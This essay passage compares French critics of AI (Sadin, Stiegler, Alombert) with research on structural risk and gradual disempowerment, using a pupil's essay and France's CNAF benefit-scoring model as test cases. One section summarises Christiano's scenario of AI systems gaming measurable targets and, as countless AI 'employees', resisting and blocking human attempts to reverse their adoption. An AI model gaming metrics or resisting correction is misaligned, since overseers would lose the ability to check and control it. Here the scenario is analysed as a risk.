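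On this view, invented aids had formed our pupil's mind before she used the chatbot. She could think about lying because she had learned a language and an alphabet, had read stories about liars, and had a teacher who showed her how to test a claim against an objection. Sadin, by contrast, credits everyone with a natural capacity to judge freely and an inexhaustible creative potential. In a passage of his 2016 book that Sutherland translates, he defends a "natural right to use our subjectivity". For him, the chatbot comes between the pupil and a power she already has, whereas for Stiegler it replaces some of the aids that formed her, so we have to ask which aids would make her more capable.

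### Proletarianisation

Marx used "proletarian" for a worker who owns nothing but his capacity to work. Stiegler took the idea from Marx but stressed the loss of knowledge instead. In Alombert's summary, proletarianisation happens when people put their knowledge into a machine and cannot take it back.

In *La Société automatique* (2015), Stiegler described three stages in the loss of knowledge. In the nineteenth century, machines took over the know-how of weavers and other craftsmen. In the twentieth, marketing and mass media took over much of people's knowledge of how to live, such as how to cook or what to do on a Sunday. Automated systems are now taking over theoretical knowledge, because an organisation can act on the correlations its software finds even if no one can explain them.

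Since the definition concerns knowledge, not income, powerful people can be proletarians too. One of Stiegler's examples is Alan Greenspan, the former head of the American central bank, who told Congress during the 2008 financial crisis that he had found a flaw in the model he used to understand the world. Stiegler took this as a confession that the man in charge of the system no longer knew how it worked.

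Whether a technology is a remedy or a poison depends largely on whether people can take back the knowledge they put into it. If the pupil writes down an argument in her notebook, she can forget it and relearn it later by rereading the page. If she copies out the chatbot's essay, the page contains an argument she never made. Alombert calls this habit a "proletarianisation of expression", in which the ability to write passes into software as the weaver's skill passed into the loom. She points out that writing uses memory, because we write from what we have lived through, and imagination, because we have to picture a reader. An essay on lying might draw on the time the pupil lied to her brother, which the chatbot's essay would leave out unless she mentioned it.

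Strictly speaking, the definition fits this pupil less well than it fits an adult who used to write, because she may not yet have the skill to lose. She is more like a weaver's daughter who grows up after the looms have arrived. Stiegler could reply that the knowledge belonged to a community before it belonged to anyone in it, so the community can lose it even if no individual forgets anything.

Alombert relies on a 2025 deskilling study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and after the first session most of them could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written. In a final session, some of these users wrote unaided, and their connectivity was still weaker than that of people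 who had practised without help. Only 18 people took part in that session, and some of them had switched the other way, from writing unaided to using ChatGPT. Alombert's 2025 article repeats the phrase "cerebral atrophy", which is much too strong for a study that measured brain activity during a task. By June 2026 she had accepted that the study might not be representative.

Sadin agrees with most of this. His complaint that generative AI speaks a dead language, which he calls "thanatologos", resembles Alombert's fear that the technology makes everyone write alike. In *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, Sadin also traces the "dispossession" of the masses to the Industrial Revolution and draws on Marx's idea of alienation, in which workers no longer recognise themselves in their work or its results. He gives most credit to the English designer and socialist William Morris, who urged people to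 cultivate their talents and saw craftwork as the best setting for doing so.

Sadin and Stiegler also agree that automated decisions are made too fast for people to reflect on them. Stiegler's 2015 book draws heavily on Rouvroy and Berns's work on algorithmic governmentality. In the 2026 conversation, Verdier mentions a student who got the best mark because the same AI had written the paper and read it. This is only an anecdote, but it describes something all of them fear, since neither the student's judgment of the subject nor the teacher's judgment of the student was ever formed.

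Alombert worries more than Sadin about AI's effect on culture as a whole. She argues that new ideas come from people who interpret the past in their own way, and that statistical models eliminate such contributions because they are rare in the data. The mathematical proofs of 2026 refute this as a general claim, and they also count against Sadin's view that machines mostly restate the past. Her claim remains plausible for school essays, however. If thirty pupils ask the same chatbot about lying, their teacher may well read thirty versions of the same essay, and the class will have little to argue about.

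### Are there natural faculties to defend?

Sadin opposes Silicon Valley's "radical antihumanism", its premise that human judgment is deficient, with his own humanism. Sutherland thinks this humanism sets a standard that nobody can meet. If people are free only when nothing technical constrains them, every tool and institution becomes an obstacle to freedom. A dictionary then differs from a chatbot only in degree, so Sadin cannot say that AI is unprecedented.

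Sutherland adds that such a standard turns criticism into self-purification, in which readers keep trying and failing to rid themselves of technical influences. Sadin describes his 2018 book as a tool that helps readers determine themselves in "the exquisite sensation of touching printed pages". But printing is also a technique, and Thamus would have rejected it for the same reason he rejected writing.

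Sutherland's most useful objection is that people learn to think critically through methods that somebody has to teach, such as reading a text closely, taking notes and comparing sources. Sadin's talk of innate faculties hides this work and makes it hard to see what schools and universities contribute. It also leaves him with a weak argument against automation, because he tends to defend whatever he thinks a machine cannot do. Once software can write a decent essay on lying, he needs a reason why a pupil should still write one, and that she benefits from learning how is a better reason than her dignity.

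Sadin can answer much of this, partly from his own books. An ideal that nobody reaches can still help us compare cases. A doctor can tell that a patient's lungs are getting worse without having seen a perfect pair. Similarly, a teacher can say that a pupil judges less independently than last year without supposing that the pupil was ever free of all influence.

Sadin also does not have to believe in a human nature outside history. In *Surveillance globale* (2009), he mocked Plato, Rousseau, Heidegger and Guy Debord for naively appealing to a timeless "human". In his fable of the nightingales, he says that their talent for singing is "not at all innate", so they give up an apprenticeship as well as a gift when they adopt the composing device. A few pages later, he writes that before industrialisation workers sometimes formed a single body with their tools. Based on these passages, he could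 argue that the pupil needs her pen and her teacher, and that the chatbot harms her because it lets her skip the practice through which people learn to think.

This is the best version of Sadin's position, but he does not keep to it. The same introduction is titled "The process of denaturing" and speaks of the worker's "natural capacities" for using his mind and hands. Sébastien Navarro, who admires Sadin, argues in À contretemps that Sadin sometimes idealises a "humanist" past before the machines. Navarro writes that the old school of chalk and blackboard trained minds but also drilled and beat children. Some teachers before the First World War gave their pupils rulers to hold like rifles. In Stiegler's terms, schooling too has always been a *pharmakon*, both remedy and poison.

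Stiegler and Alombert have the opposite difficulty. If tools have always formed human beings, chatbots will form new kinds of human beings, and it is not obvious why that should be worse. Alombert answers that human beings have a special ability to break with automatic behaviour and produce something singular, especially when they interpret or decide. She also appeals to Immanuel Kant, who in 1784 mocked the man who lets a book understand for him and a doctor choose his diet, and who need not think so long as he can pay. She contrasts Kant's motto for the Enlightenment, "Dare to know!", with "Osez l'IA" (Dare AI), the slogan of a plan the French government launched in July 2025 to get more companies to use AI.

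Like Sadin, Alombert defends a human capacity and the Enlightenment ideal of thinking for oneself. She differs from him in holding that people acquire this capacity with the help of techniques. A jazz pianist, for example, can improvise because she has practised scales until playing them is automatic. The difference matters for schools because if pupils' judgment is a natural gift, taking away the chatbot may be enough, but if they have to acquire it, they also need someone to teach them to write.

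### When handing over a task helps

Sadin accepts that some uses of AI do no harm. In his call for a protest against the 2025 AI summit in Paris, which Green Left published in English, he distinguishes three kinds of AI. People remain in charge of the kind that improves the energy efficiency of aircraft. He objects to the other two: systems that interpret situations and recommend responses, and systems that produce language, images and sounds. Andrada-Zurita likewise finds that Sadin recognises the conveniences of new technologies but dwells mainly on their risks.

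Stiegler thought that handing a task over to technology can make people more capable. Geometry would hardly have been possible without written proofs, because nobody can hold a long proof in mind and check every step. He also welcomed some automation of jobs. He distinguished employment, which pays people to carry out procedures, from work, in which they develop and share knowledge. If machines carried out more of the procedures, society could pay people to spend the time they gained on such work. Sadin defends existing jobs more than Stiegler does, because he expects no new sector to employ the people who lose them.

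Alombert judges a tool by whether people have learned the skill it extends. She says children should count on their fingers and multiply on paper before they use a calculator, and should write with a pencil and construct arguments before they write prompts. Verdier adds that French naval officers begin their training on a sailing ship. The advice is sensible, but Alombert overstates it when she says that we must retrace the whole technical past. People can learn to type without first learning to cut a quill, so schools still have to decide which earlier skills matter.

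The same chatbot can support our pupil's learning or replace it. By this test, she could use one well in a year or two, for example by writing her own essay on lying and then asking for the strongest objection to it. Verdier says that many French students already load their course notes into an AI system and have it help them revise.

Alombert does not think the choice should rest with the pupil. Lemoine asked her why she treats AI mainly as a poison when a *pharmakon* can also be a remedy. She replied that algorithms in general are a *pharmakon*, but that the generative AI now supplied by the largest companies has an "intrinsically toxic" business model. These companies profit if users become dependent, so they design chatbots that say "I", agree with people and supply finished answers. In her summary for Université Paris 8's *Critique de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2024), a conference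 she helped to organise, she had already asked whether a "positive pharmacology" was still possible. Her verdict on today's chatbots is close to Sadin's, but she blames their design and ownership, which people could change.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

Sadin's main remedy is refusal. He writes in the 2025 book that political leaders and the rest of us should have called for an outright ban when ChatGPT appeared. According to L'échappée, the book's last part has chapters on "the great illusion of regulation" and on "a Luddism for our time". The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s to protect their trades. Jean Lassègue, a historian of computing, pointed out at the Paris 8 conference that they had to use other machines to do this, so machines were both poison and remedy for them. In Yorkshire they smashed cloth-cutting frames with heavy hammers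 that came from the same workshop as the frames.

Sadin's counter-summit took place on the afternoon of 10 February 2025 at the Théâtre de la Concorde, close to the official summit in the Grand Palais. *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025), a statement by the Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices, an alliance of artists' unions, gives the event's title as "For a humanism of our time" and names the French journalists' union SNJ as co-organiser. Sadin wanted people to hear from those who already worked alongside AI, including translators whom publishers paid less to correct machine translations. He also wanted them to hear about schools where pupils used ChatGPT for homework and teachers had lost their sense of purpose. He complained that the official summit had left out education altogether.

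Sadin was stricter than some of his allies. Organisations that collect royalties for artists wanted AI companies to pay for the works they use. He called this demand flawed, arguing that anyone who asks for payment implicitly accepts that machines should take over creative work. He wanted each profession to draw up a charter of minimum demands without waiting for legislators, whom he thought too dazzled by digital innovation to help.

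Sadin told Libération that the event drew a crowd but that the enthusiasm then died down. He therefore ended the 2025 book with a practical guide that sets out seven demands he regards as non-negotiable and seven kinds of action. He gave people two or three years to make themselves heard before automation became too entrenched to undo. Navarro senses that Sadin no longer quite believes in his own demands. His call to action is in tension with his claim that people almost never recover faculties they have given up. The short deadline eases this tension a little, because people can still refuse before the loss is complete.

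David Forest had already raised a more practical objection in a French law journal in 2019. In the passage Sutherland quotes, Forest writes that Sadin offers no prospect except "relying on all those concerned to conduct their own affairs". He thinks this leads back, against Sadin's intentions, to the technology industry's dislike of politics.

Suppose the pupil's 29 classmates let the chatbot write their essays and get 15 out of 20, while she spends her weekend writing her own and gets 12. If university places depend on marks, her refusal lowers her chances of getting one and changes nothing for the others. Many of them might prefer a class in which nobody used the chatbot, but none of them can bring that about by refusing alone. A rule for the whole class could, such as one requiring pupils to write their essays in the classroom.

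Forest was writing about the 2018 book, and Sadin's later proposals partly answer him. Unions can negotiate a charter, and people can organise refusal through associations. Three days before the counter-summit, Hiatus' *Pour résister à l’IA et son monde !* (2025) announced a coalition of French civil society organisations against the mass deployment of AI. The union for American film and television writers had already won a contract in 2023, after a 148-day strike, that let writers use AI with the studio's consent but barred studios from requiring it.

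But that contract binds the studios because American law enforces it. French unions also need labour law to extend an agreement to a whole industry. Sadin's distrust of legislators therefore weakens his remedy. Pupils have no employer to strike against, and the rule that would help this pupil would have to come from her school or the education ministry.

### Different tools, different lessons

Alombert follows Stiegler in recommending what he called "adoption", which means that societies should limit harmful digital products and develop others that suit their needs. This differs from both adapting to whatever Silicon Valley sells and rejecting digital technology altogether. One limit she favours is a rule against chatbots that say "I", since the word leads users to confide in a program as if it were a person. She also suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, which could support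 new creative work and collaborative platforms.

She has helped to develop one alternative tool, with colleagues in information science and a programmer. It transcribes recorded talks and other videos, so a user can type a word and go straight to the moment when somebody says it. Our pupil could type "lying" and find the places in several lectures where philosophers discuss it. This would save her hours of searching, but she would still have to listen to the philosophers, notice where they disagree and make up her mind.

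In another of Alombert's examples, this one involving writing, the artist Judith Deschamps uses a language model to help older people, some of them ill, tell the stories of their lives. She trained it on her own conversations with them, so it draws on what they have said rather than on an average of the internet. The software helps people who struggle to express themselves, and Deschamps is still there to talk to them.

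The best evidence that a chatbot's design affects learning comes from an experiment in mathematics lessons, published in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Some pupils practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a version of the same model that was told to withhold the answer and give hints, which teachers had helped to write. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48 per cent, but when its users took an exam without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had practised without AI. The version with hints raised practice marks by 127 per cent, and its users did about as well in the exam as the pupils who had practised without AI.

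This supports Alombert's claim that the same technology can help or harm depending on how people design it. It also partly supports Sadin, because even the better version did not improve exam results, and most pupils have the ordinary version on their phones. An essay also has no single answer to withhold, unlike a mathematics problem.

Some critics think better designs don't solve the problem. At the Paris 8 conference, the political theorist Félix Tréguer argued that transparency rules and "frugal" models mainly serve to make a contested technology acceptable, and he called for refusing AI outright. His criticism applies directly to Alombert, who recommends small, frugal models. It has some force when a school buys a well-designed tutor and then uses it to justify employing fewer teachers, but less against the video search tool, which no school could treat as a substitute for a teacher.

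A better tool does not help if pupils have no reason to choose it over a chatbot that will write the whole essay. Alombert therefore wants teachers to give marks for original interpretation and group work, because she believes neither can be automated. That is too optimistic, since a chatbot given a pupil's earlier essays can imitate the pupil fairly well. A teacher would learn more by asking pupils a few questions about the work they hand in, but could not do this every week with 150 pupils.

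## The comparison with structural risk and gradual disempowerment

Researchers in AI policy use the term structural risk for harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, without any accident or malicious user. For example, a pupil who writes her own essays while her classmates use a chatbot may miss a university place. Some researchers think such pressures could slowly deprive people of most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state, a process they call gradual disempowerment. These researchers often reach conclusions close to Sadin's, but they start from economics and international politics. Neither side appears to cite the other, which is less surprising given that English-speaking scholars have taken little notice of him.

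### The slope and the avalanche

Analysts used to divide the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. After an avalanche, asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking which skier set it off.

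One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples is the railways of 1914. European armies had planned their mobilisation around train timetables, so a government that waited while its neighbour mobilised risked losing the war in the first weeks. Many historians think this pressure helped to turn a crisis into a world war, even though the trains worked properly and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared that AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. A country whose submarines can survive an attack has no need to strike first. If AI made submarines easy to find, each side would have more reason to do so in a crisis, even if the software never made a mistake.

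Structural explanations tend to excuse people. In an online debate, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah said the word "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Sadin, who blames companies, ministers and management theorists, would call this an excuse. He would be right about a company that lobbies for weak rules and then claims that competition leaves it no choice. But blaming people does little to help the pupil, whose classmates mean no harm.

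### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, described a slow catastrophe in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Machine learning makes it easier to reach any goal people can measure, because software can try vast numbers of actions and keep whatever raises the score. It helps much less with goals that nobody can measure well. A police force can reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it, without preventing any crime. An adviser can get better at persuading people without helping them find out what is true, or make them feel more certain without adding to their knowledge.

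For a while the measures and the real goals roughly agree, and people get richer. As the systems improve, the measures and goals diverge. It then becomes hard to tell how things stand, because the systems have learned to raise the figures people would consult.

An adviser who removes my doubts without informing me has aletheic power in Sadin's sense. But Christiano can explain such an adviser without any doctrine about human deficiency. A company can produce one just by measuring how satisfied its users are and training its software accordingly.

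Christiano also explained why people might be unable to turn back. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined a society that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". Almost everyone doing anything in the world would then be an AI that did not want to reverse the change, and together these AIs could stop anybody who tried. Unlike Sadin's argument, this one requires machines that resist.

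In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, first circulated in 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the slow scenario "accumulative", as distinct from a "decisive" catastrophe caused by a single event, such as an AI seizing power. In the accumulative scenario, a society suffers harms it could survive one at a time, including manipulation, surveillance, loss of trust and economic disruption. Together they wear down its ability to recover, until a shock it would once have absorbed, such as an attack on the electricity grid, brings it down. Sadin worries about nearly all of these harms, but he doesn't expect such a collapse and objects instead to how smoothly the society he describes runs.

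### How people become unnecessary

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without hostile machines, a final shock or "any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". They begin by asking why large institutions serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and another is that the institutions cannot run without people.

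In most rich countries, people get most of their income from work. Firms pay them because they need workers, and the economy produces food, housing and holidays because people have wages to spend on them. If AI came to do most jobs for less money, firms would spend more on chips and electricity and less on wages, so a growing share of what the country makes would go to data centres and to other firms, some of which AI systems might also manage. The country would get richer by official measures, but most people would have less influence over what it produces.

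Culture has depended on people to remember and pass on songs, customs and beliefs, so a custom that ruins everyone who adopts it tends to run out of followers. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade its members to have children, have almost died out. If AI systems write most texts, and other AI systems select and summarise them, ideas can spread without relying on people who would suffer from them.

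Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A ruler who has lost the consent of all three cannot raise money or keep order, so rulers have often had to bargain. AI could produce taxable wealth without many workers, guard government buildings without soldiers who might refuse to fire, and process files without clerks who might leak them. Elections might continue, but a government would have less to fear from ignoring the result and less to gain from keeping its people healthy and educated.

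People who see this coming may still be unable to hold back. A haulage firm that keeps its human planners has to charge more than a rival that has replaced them, and it loses customers until it replaces them too or closes. A country that protects the planners' jobs by law may lose haulage business to its neighbour. Like the pupil, neither can change the outcome by holding back on its own.

Losses in one system then weaken the defences in the others. People with lower wages have less money for unions, newspapers and campaigns, while companies with higher profits have more to spend on lobbying. A government that no longer depends on taxes on wages has less reason to protect wage earners. If AI also shapes public opinion, voters may not think to ask for protection. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that a fix to one system will last while the others deteriorate.

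People who worry about gradual disempowerment believe it could end with humans permanently losing control over the future, and perhaps being unable to feed themselves. Making every AI obedient would not prevent this, because a company with a perfectly obedient AI can still do what competition rewards.

### Would people let it happen?

Critics asked why people with obedient and very capable AI would put up with this, since they could ask the AI to warn them when they were losing influence and to help them keep it. Kulveit replied in a February 2025 essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, which compares such arguments to the fairground trick of moving a pea from one shell to another. People who make them show that one part of the system is under control and assume, without saying so, that the rest will take care of itself. For instance, an AI may loyally serve the head of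 a company, but the market already limits what that person can want.

The reply identifies a real habit, but it doesn't refute the objection. Good advice has sometimes helped rivals to coordinate. Chemists explained in 1974 that certain gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut their production. That case was easier because only a few firms made the gases and substitutes were feasible, whereas nobody has proposed a substitute for cheap labour.

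Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, people would keep some jobs even if AI did everything better, but those jobs might not pay enough to live on. People would still have work because it would be more profitable to use scarce computing power for whatever AI did best and leave the rest to them. But if a computer can do an hour of a translator's work for ten cents, nobody will pay the translator more than ten cents an hour for the same result.

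People would also still own the firms. Shareholders could live well without working, and the state could tax them to support everyone else. Influence would then depend on property, but most people have little of it, and its value depends on the state's willingness to enforce property rights. Christiano had already distinguished more wealth on paper from more control over resources.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the point about the state in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares AI with oil. Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect schools and courts, because they can do without a productive population. Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a settled democracy before it found North Sea oil in 1969, and the money has not weakened its democracy. This suggests that strong institutions can survive such a windfall if they are already in place.

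*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the scenario to four steps: AI becomes capable, firms adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. An ordinary welfare payment would prevent the last step. This version is easier to test than the original theory, but it leaves out most of what the original says about culture and the state.

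*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes an assumption it attributes to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their place. But AI depends on chip factories, power stations, investors and a minimum of public order. The objection is serious for Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which society weakens as AI advances. It is weaker against the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which the economy is booming. Even there, though, millions of people with no wages might well vote to close the data centres, or attack them, while they still could.

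The theory is still mostly an argument about incentives. "Gradual Disempowerment" calls for more research and data, and it is hard to name a country where AI has yet made the government noticeably less attentive to its people.

### Authority and bargaining power

Joshua Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) comes closest to joining the two lines of thought. Krook accepts the idea of gradual disempowerment and applies it to the individual. He argues that people may lose their decision-making skills once it no longer makes sense to rely on human decisions, and that the greatest danger is that humans will become more like machines. This last concern resembles Sadin's, but Krook denies that such skills are innate and permanent, whereas Sadin calls them natural.

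Sadin and Kulveit disagree first about what drives the change. In 2016, Sadin attributed it mainly to Silicon Valley's missionaries and their doctrine that humans are deficient. If every executive there came to deeply respect human judgment, his account implies that the main cause would be gone. In Kulveit's account little would change, because a company that respected human judgment would still have to automate or lose its customers. Sadin moved closer to this view in 2025, when he described a coalition of interests instead. He still doesn't explain why a member with second thoughts finds it so hard to leave the coalition, and competition would explain it.

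The French sociologist Dominique Boullier gives most weight to infrastructure and finance in his *Déshumanités numériques*. On this view, a company that has borrowed billions for data centres must find uses for them whatever its engineers think of humanity, so critics would learn more from its loan agreements than from its manifestos. This adds to both of the other accounts. Competition in AI is extremely expensive, and particular investors decide to fund it, so it is neither an ideology nor inevitable.

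The two accounts also differ over how people lose power. The warehouse picker with a headset obeys a voice all day, but the boxes do not move without him, so he can strike. If a robot replaces him, the orders stop and he is free of the injunctive power Sadin describes, but he is worse off because he has lost his wage and his means of pressing for a better one. Kulveit's theory explains his new situation well, but it explains less about a judge who signs whatever the risk form recommends. She keeps her salary and her legal powers, and no competitor is about to displace her, but she has lost influence over her own decisions because she treats the form as the truth.

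The danger Sadin describes doesn't require advanced technology, since even a crude score can decide whether someone gets a loan. The danger Kulveit describes requires AI that does most human work at least as well as people and more cheaply, though it need not be a superintelligence. If Sadin is right, the harm began years ago, whereas most of what Kulveit fears has yet to happen.

They would also disagree about a future in which AI ran everything kindly. Sadin would condemn it because people would still be following instructions all day, even if the instructions were good. Kulveit and colleagues would ask what kept the AI kind, since people's comfort would last only as long as it continued to treat them well.

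Each account exposes a weakness in the other's remedies. Sadin wants people to refuse, and professions to draw up their own demands. Refusal works when the people refusing are needed. The Hollywood writers won their contract in 2023 because the studios could not make scripts without them, but a strike by people whose work a machine can do costs the employer nothing. Kulveit's argument therefore gives Sadin a better reason for his deadline of two or three years than the one he offers.

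*Gradual Disempowerment* recommends international coordination, regulation and "carefully moderating the growth of influence from AI". It also considers AI tools that would represent people's interests for them. Sadin would see using such tools as the surrender he warns about, and he would have a point, because a citizen who cannot judge whether an AI represents her well has one more system to obey. Kulveit and his co-authors also acknowledge that they used Claude and ChatGPT to help write and edit their paper, which by Sadin's standards is inconsistent with their warning.

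Some evidence would count against one theory but not the other. Sadin's central claim would be seriously weakened if people who had used AI for years still rejected its bad advice and did as well as ever without it, even if half of them had lost their jobs. Kulveit's would be seriously weakened if governments remained attentive to people whose work they did not need. Pensioners are a difficult case for Kulveit's theory because they do little paid work and can't use strikes as leverage, yet European governments treat them with great care because they vote in large numbers. The theory's defenders can answer that working people pay for the pensions and hope to receive one themselves. Nobody knows how pensioners would fare in a country where hardly anyone worked.

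### A score for 13 million households

Software that helps the French state decide whose benefits to check is a test case for both accounts and for the older idea of structural risk. The family-benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), pays 13.8 million households a month. Many must report their own income and circumstances, and mistakes are common.

CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the version of the software that inspectors have used since January 2026. Every month, the software estimates each household's risk of a large and lasting overpayment, which CNAF defines as at least 600 euros over at least six months. Statisticians built it from 12,000 randomly selected files that inspectors had checked. They found such an overpayment in 18 per cent of the files and worked out which circumstances went with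 it.

The method is logistic regression, which statisticians have used since the 1950s. It works with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *b* × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ × …

Here *p* is the household's risk, *b* is the odds for a reference household, and each *r* is a number by which one circumstance multiplies the odds. These are some of the multipliers for benefits paid since the agency began to fill in claimants' income for them:

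| Circumstance | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| A legal guardian manages the file | 0.3 |
| Income of at least twice the minimum wage | 0.4 |
| Both partners work | 0.8 |
| One partner has no job | 1.3 |
| Total benefits of 200 to 1,400 euros a month | 1.8 |
| A child over 19 in the household | 2.1 |
| More than 250 euros a month in low-wage top-up | 2.6 |
| Total benefits above 1,400 euros a month | 2.9 |

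Suppose the reference household has a risk of 5 per cent (an invented figure), or odds of about 0.053. A single mother earns three quarters of the minimum wage, has a 20-year-old son at home and receives 900 euros a month in benefits, including 260 euros of the top-up for low-paid workers. Her odds are 0.053 × 1.8 × 2.1 × 2.6, or about 0.52, which is a risk of 34 per cent. A working couple who earn more than twice the minimum wage and receive 150 euros a month in benefits have odds of 0.053 × 0.8 × 0.4, which is a risk of less than 2 per cent. Neither household has done anything to deserve its score. About two thirds of households like the mother's have no such overpayment.

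Inspectors receive a list of households ranked from highest score to lowest. They may depart from it, and for home visits they also consider travel time. In 2024, under an older model, this list led to 166,000 checks. That was less than 1 per cent of all CNAF's checks, most of which are automatic corrections, but 46 per cent of inspectors' on-site checks. Seven per cent of the 166,000 ended in a finding of fraud.

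### The case before the Conseil d'État

On 15 October 2024, the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État to overturn CNAF's refusal to stop scoring claimants. One of them, Amnesty International, complained in *France* (2024) that the system treats people on the margins of society, such as disabled people and single parents, as suspects from the outset. The plaintiffs argue that the software discriminates, processes far too much personal data, and breaches Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on automated decisions at issue in the SCHUFA case.

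The agency's own documents give them some support. An ethics working group at CNAF (2025) noted that single parents accounted for 49 per cent of the top 1 per cent of scores under the old model. CNAF answers that income-dependent benefits produce more errors than others, that the law permits such criteria if they serve a legitimate aim, and that it has too few staff to check everyone. It excluded gender, address and nationality from the new model, and disability benefits dropped out when statisticians tested which variables mattered. But a model can still concentrate on single mothers without recording that they are single or mothers, if they more often have low wages and large top-ups.

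Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026, bringing the total to 25, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). By then the Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman, had told the court that the algorithm discriminated, and CNAF had published the code of its new model. The court planned to end the written phase that month, and the plaintiffs expected a hearing in the spring. There appears to have been no ruling by early December 2026. The change of model has complicated the case, because the plaintiffs are challenging a refusal that concerned the old model. La Quadrature du Net asked for the old model's code on 28 January and had not received it when it filed its next brief (La Quadrature du Net, 2026).

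### One score, three explanations

Sadin would put the score at his prescriptive level, and the important question is how closely inspectors follow it. CNAF's ethics group noted that most of the files inspectors check on the basis of the score come from the top 5 per cent. Five per cent of 13.8 million households is 690,000, so 166,000 checks could reach at most a quarter of them. Inspectors therefore have some choice within the top group, but they are unlikely to check households further down. CNAF plans to count the high-scoring files that inspectors leave unchecked for several months, as a sign of how far the score determines their decisions. That count would be a better test of Sadin's theory than most of the evidence in his books.

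His theory also draws attention to the mother, who gets a visit from an inspector because of a verdict she has never heard. But it explains poorly where that verdict came from. French civil servants built the model with an old statistical method and their own data, and they did not first have to be converted to Silicon Valley's ideas. The verdict is also provisional, since the inspector still has to find out what she was owed.

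Human judgment can treat a benefit claimant worse than an algorithm does. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that police officers request several thousand benefit checks a year and need no reason beyond their own suspicion. The association says these requests particularly target young people from ethnic minorities and poor neighbourhoods, and it brought a separate lawsuit over the practice in November. Removing the algorithm would not help the people targeted this way.

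A structural explanation starts with the 700 inspectors who can visit homes and the pressure on CNAF to recover money. In July 2026, a report by the Assemblée nationale blamed "persistent" failings for overpayments at the agency, which handled 96.5 billion euros in 2025. CNAF's April press kit reported 508.8 million euros of detected fraud, up from 449.2 million the year before. People with low, variable incomes must report their income every three months, so they make the most mistakes. A model that accurately predicts overpayments will therefore send inspectors to them, even if everyone involved wishes them well.

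This also points to a better remedy than a ban alone. Since March 2025, claimants throughout France have received income forms that CNAF has already filled in with data from employers, which should prevent many errors. But CNAF says it will probably use some of the time this saves inspectors for more checks based on the score, and no structure forced it to do that. Somebody also chose to make the model look only for overpayments, although underpayments make up a quarter of the money that checks correct. The agency's reason is that 60 per cent of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, against 10 per cent of underpayments. That is a decent reason, but the policy is still a choice that people at the agency can defend or change.

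Christiano's worry about measurement applies here too. Overpayments appear in the accounts, but people too frightened or confused to claim do not. French government statisticians estimated in 2022 that about a third of households entitled to the minimum income benefit were not claiming it. CNAF does use its data to find some people missing out on the low-wage top-up, so the same records can help identify unclaimed benefits as well as overpayments.

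Gradual disempowerment explains the least about the case as it stands. AI has replaced neither the inspectors nor the claimants. People on benefits already had little bargaining power because they cannot strike, but trade unions, charities and an ombudsman have taken up their cause, and the agency published its new code while the case was under way. Kulveit could reply that these allies are effective because the state still needs the people behind them, and one lawsuit cannot show whether he is right.

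The theory does show why the case may matter to more people later. If AI took most jobs and governments responded with payments, many households that now live on wages would be in the mother's position, and an agency would decide how closely to examine them. Much would depend on how the payments were designed. An equal sum for everyone would require no income forms, so there would be no mistakes on them to score. The Mouvement français pour un revenu de base, which campaigns for such a payment, has been among the plaintiffs since 2024.
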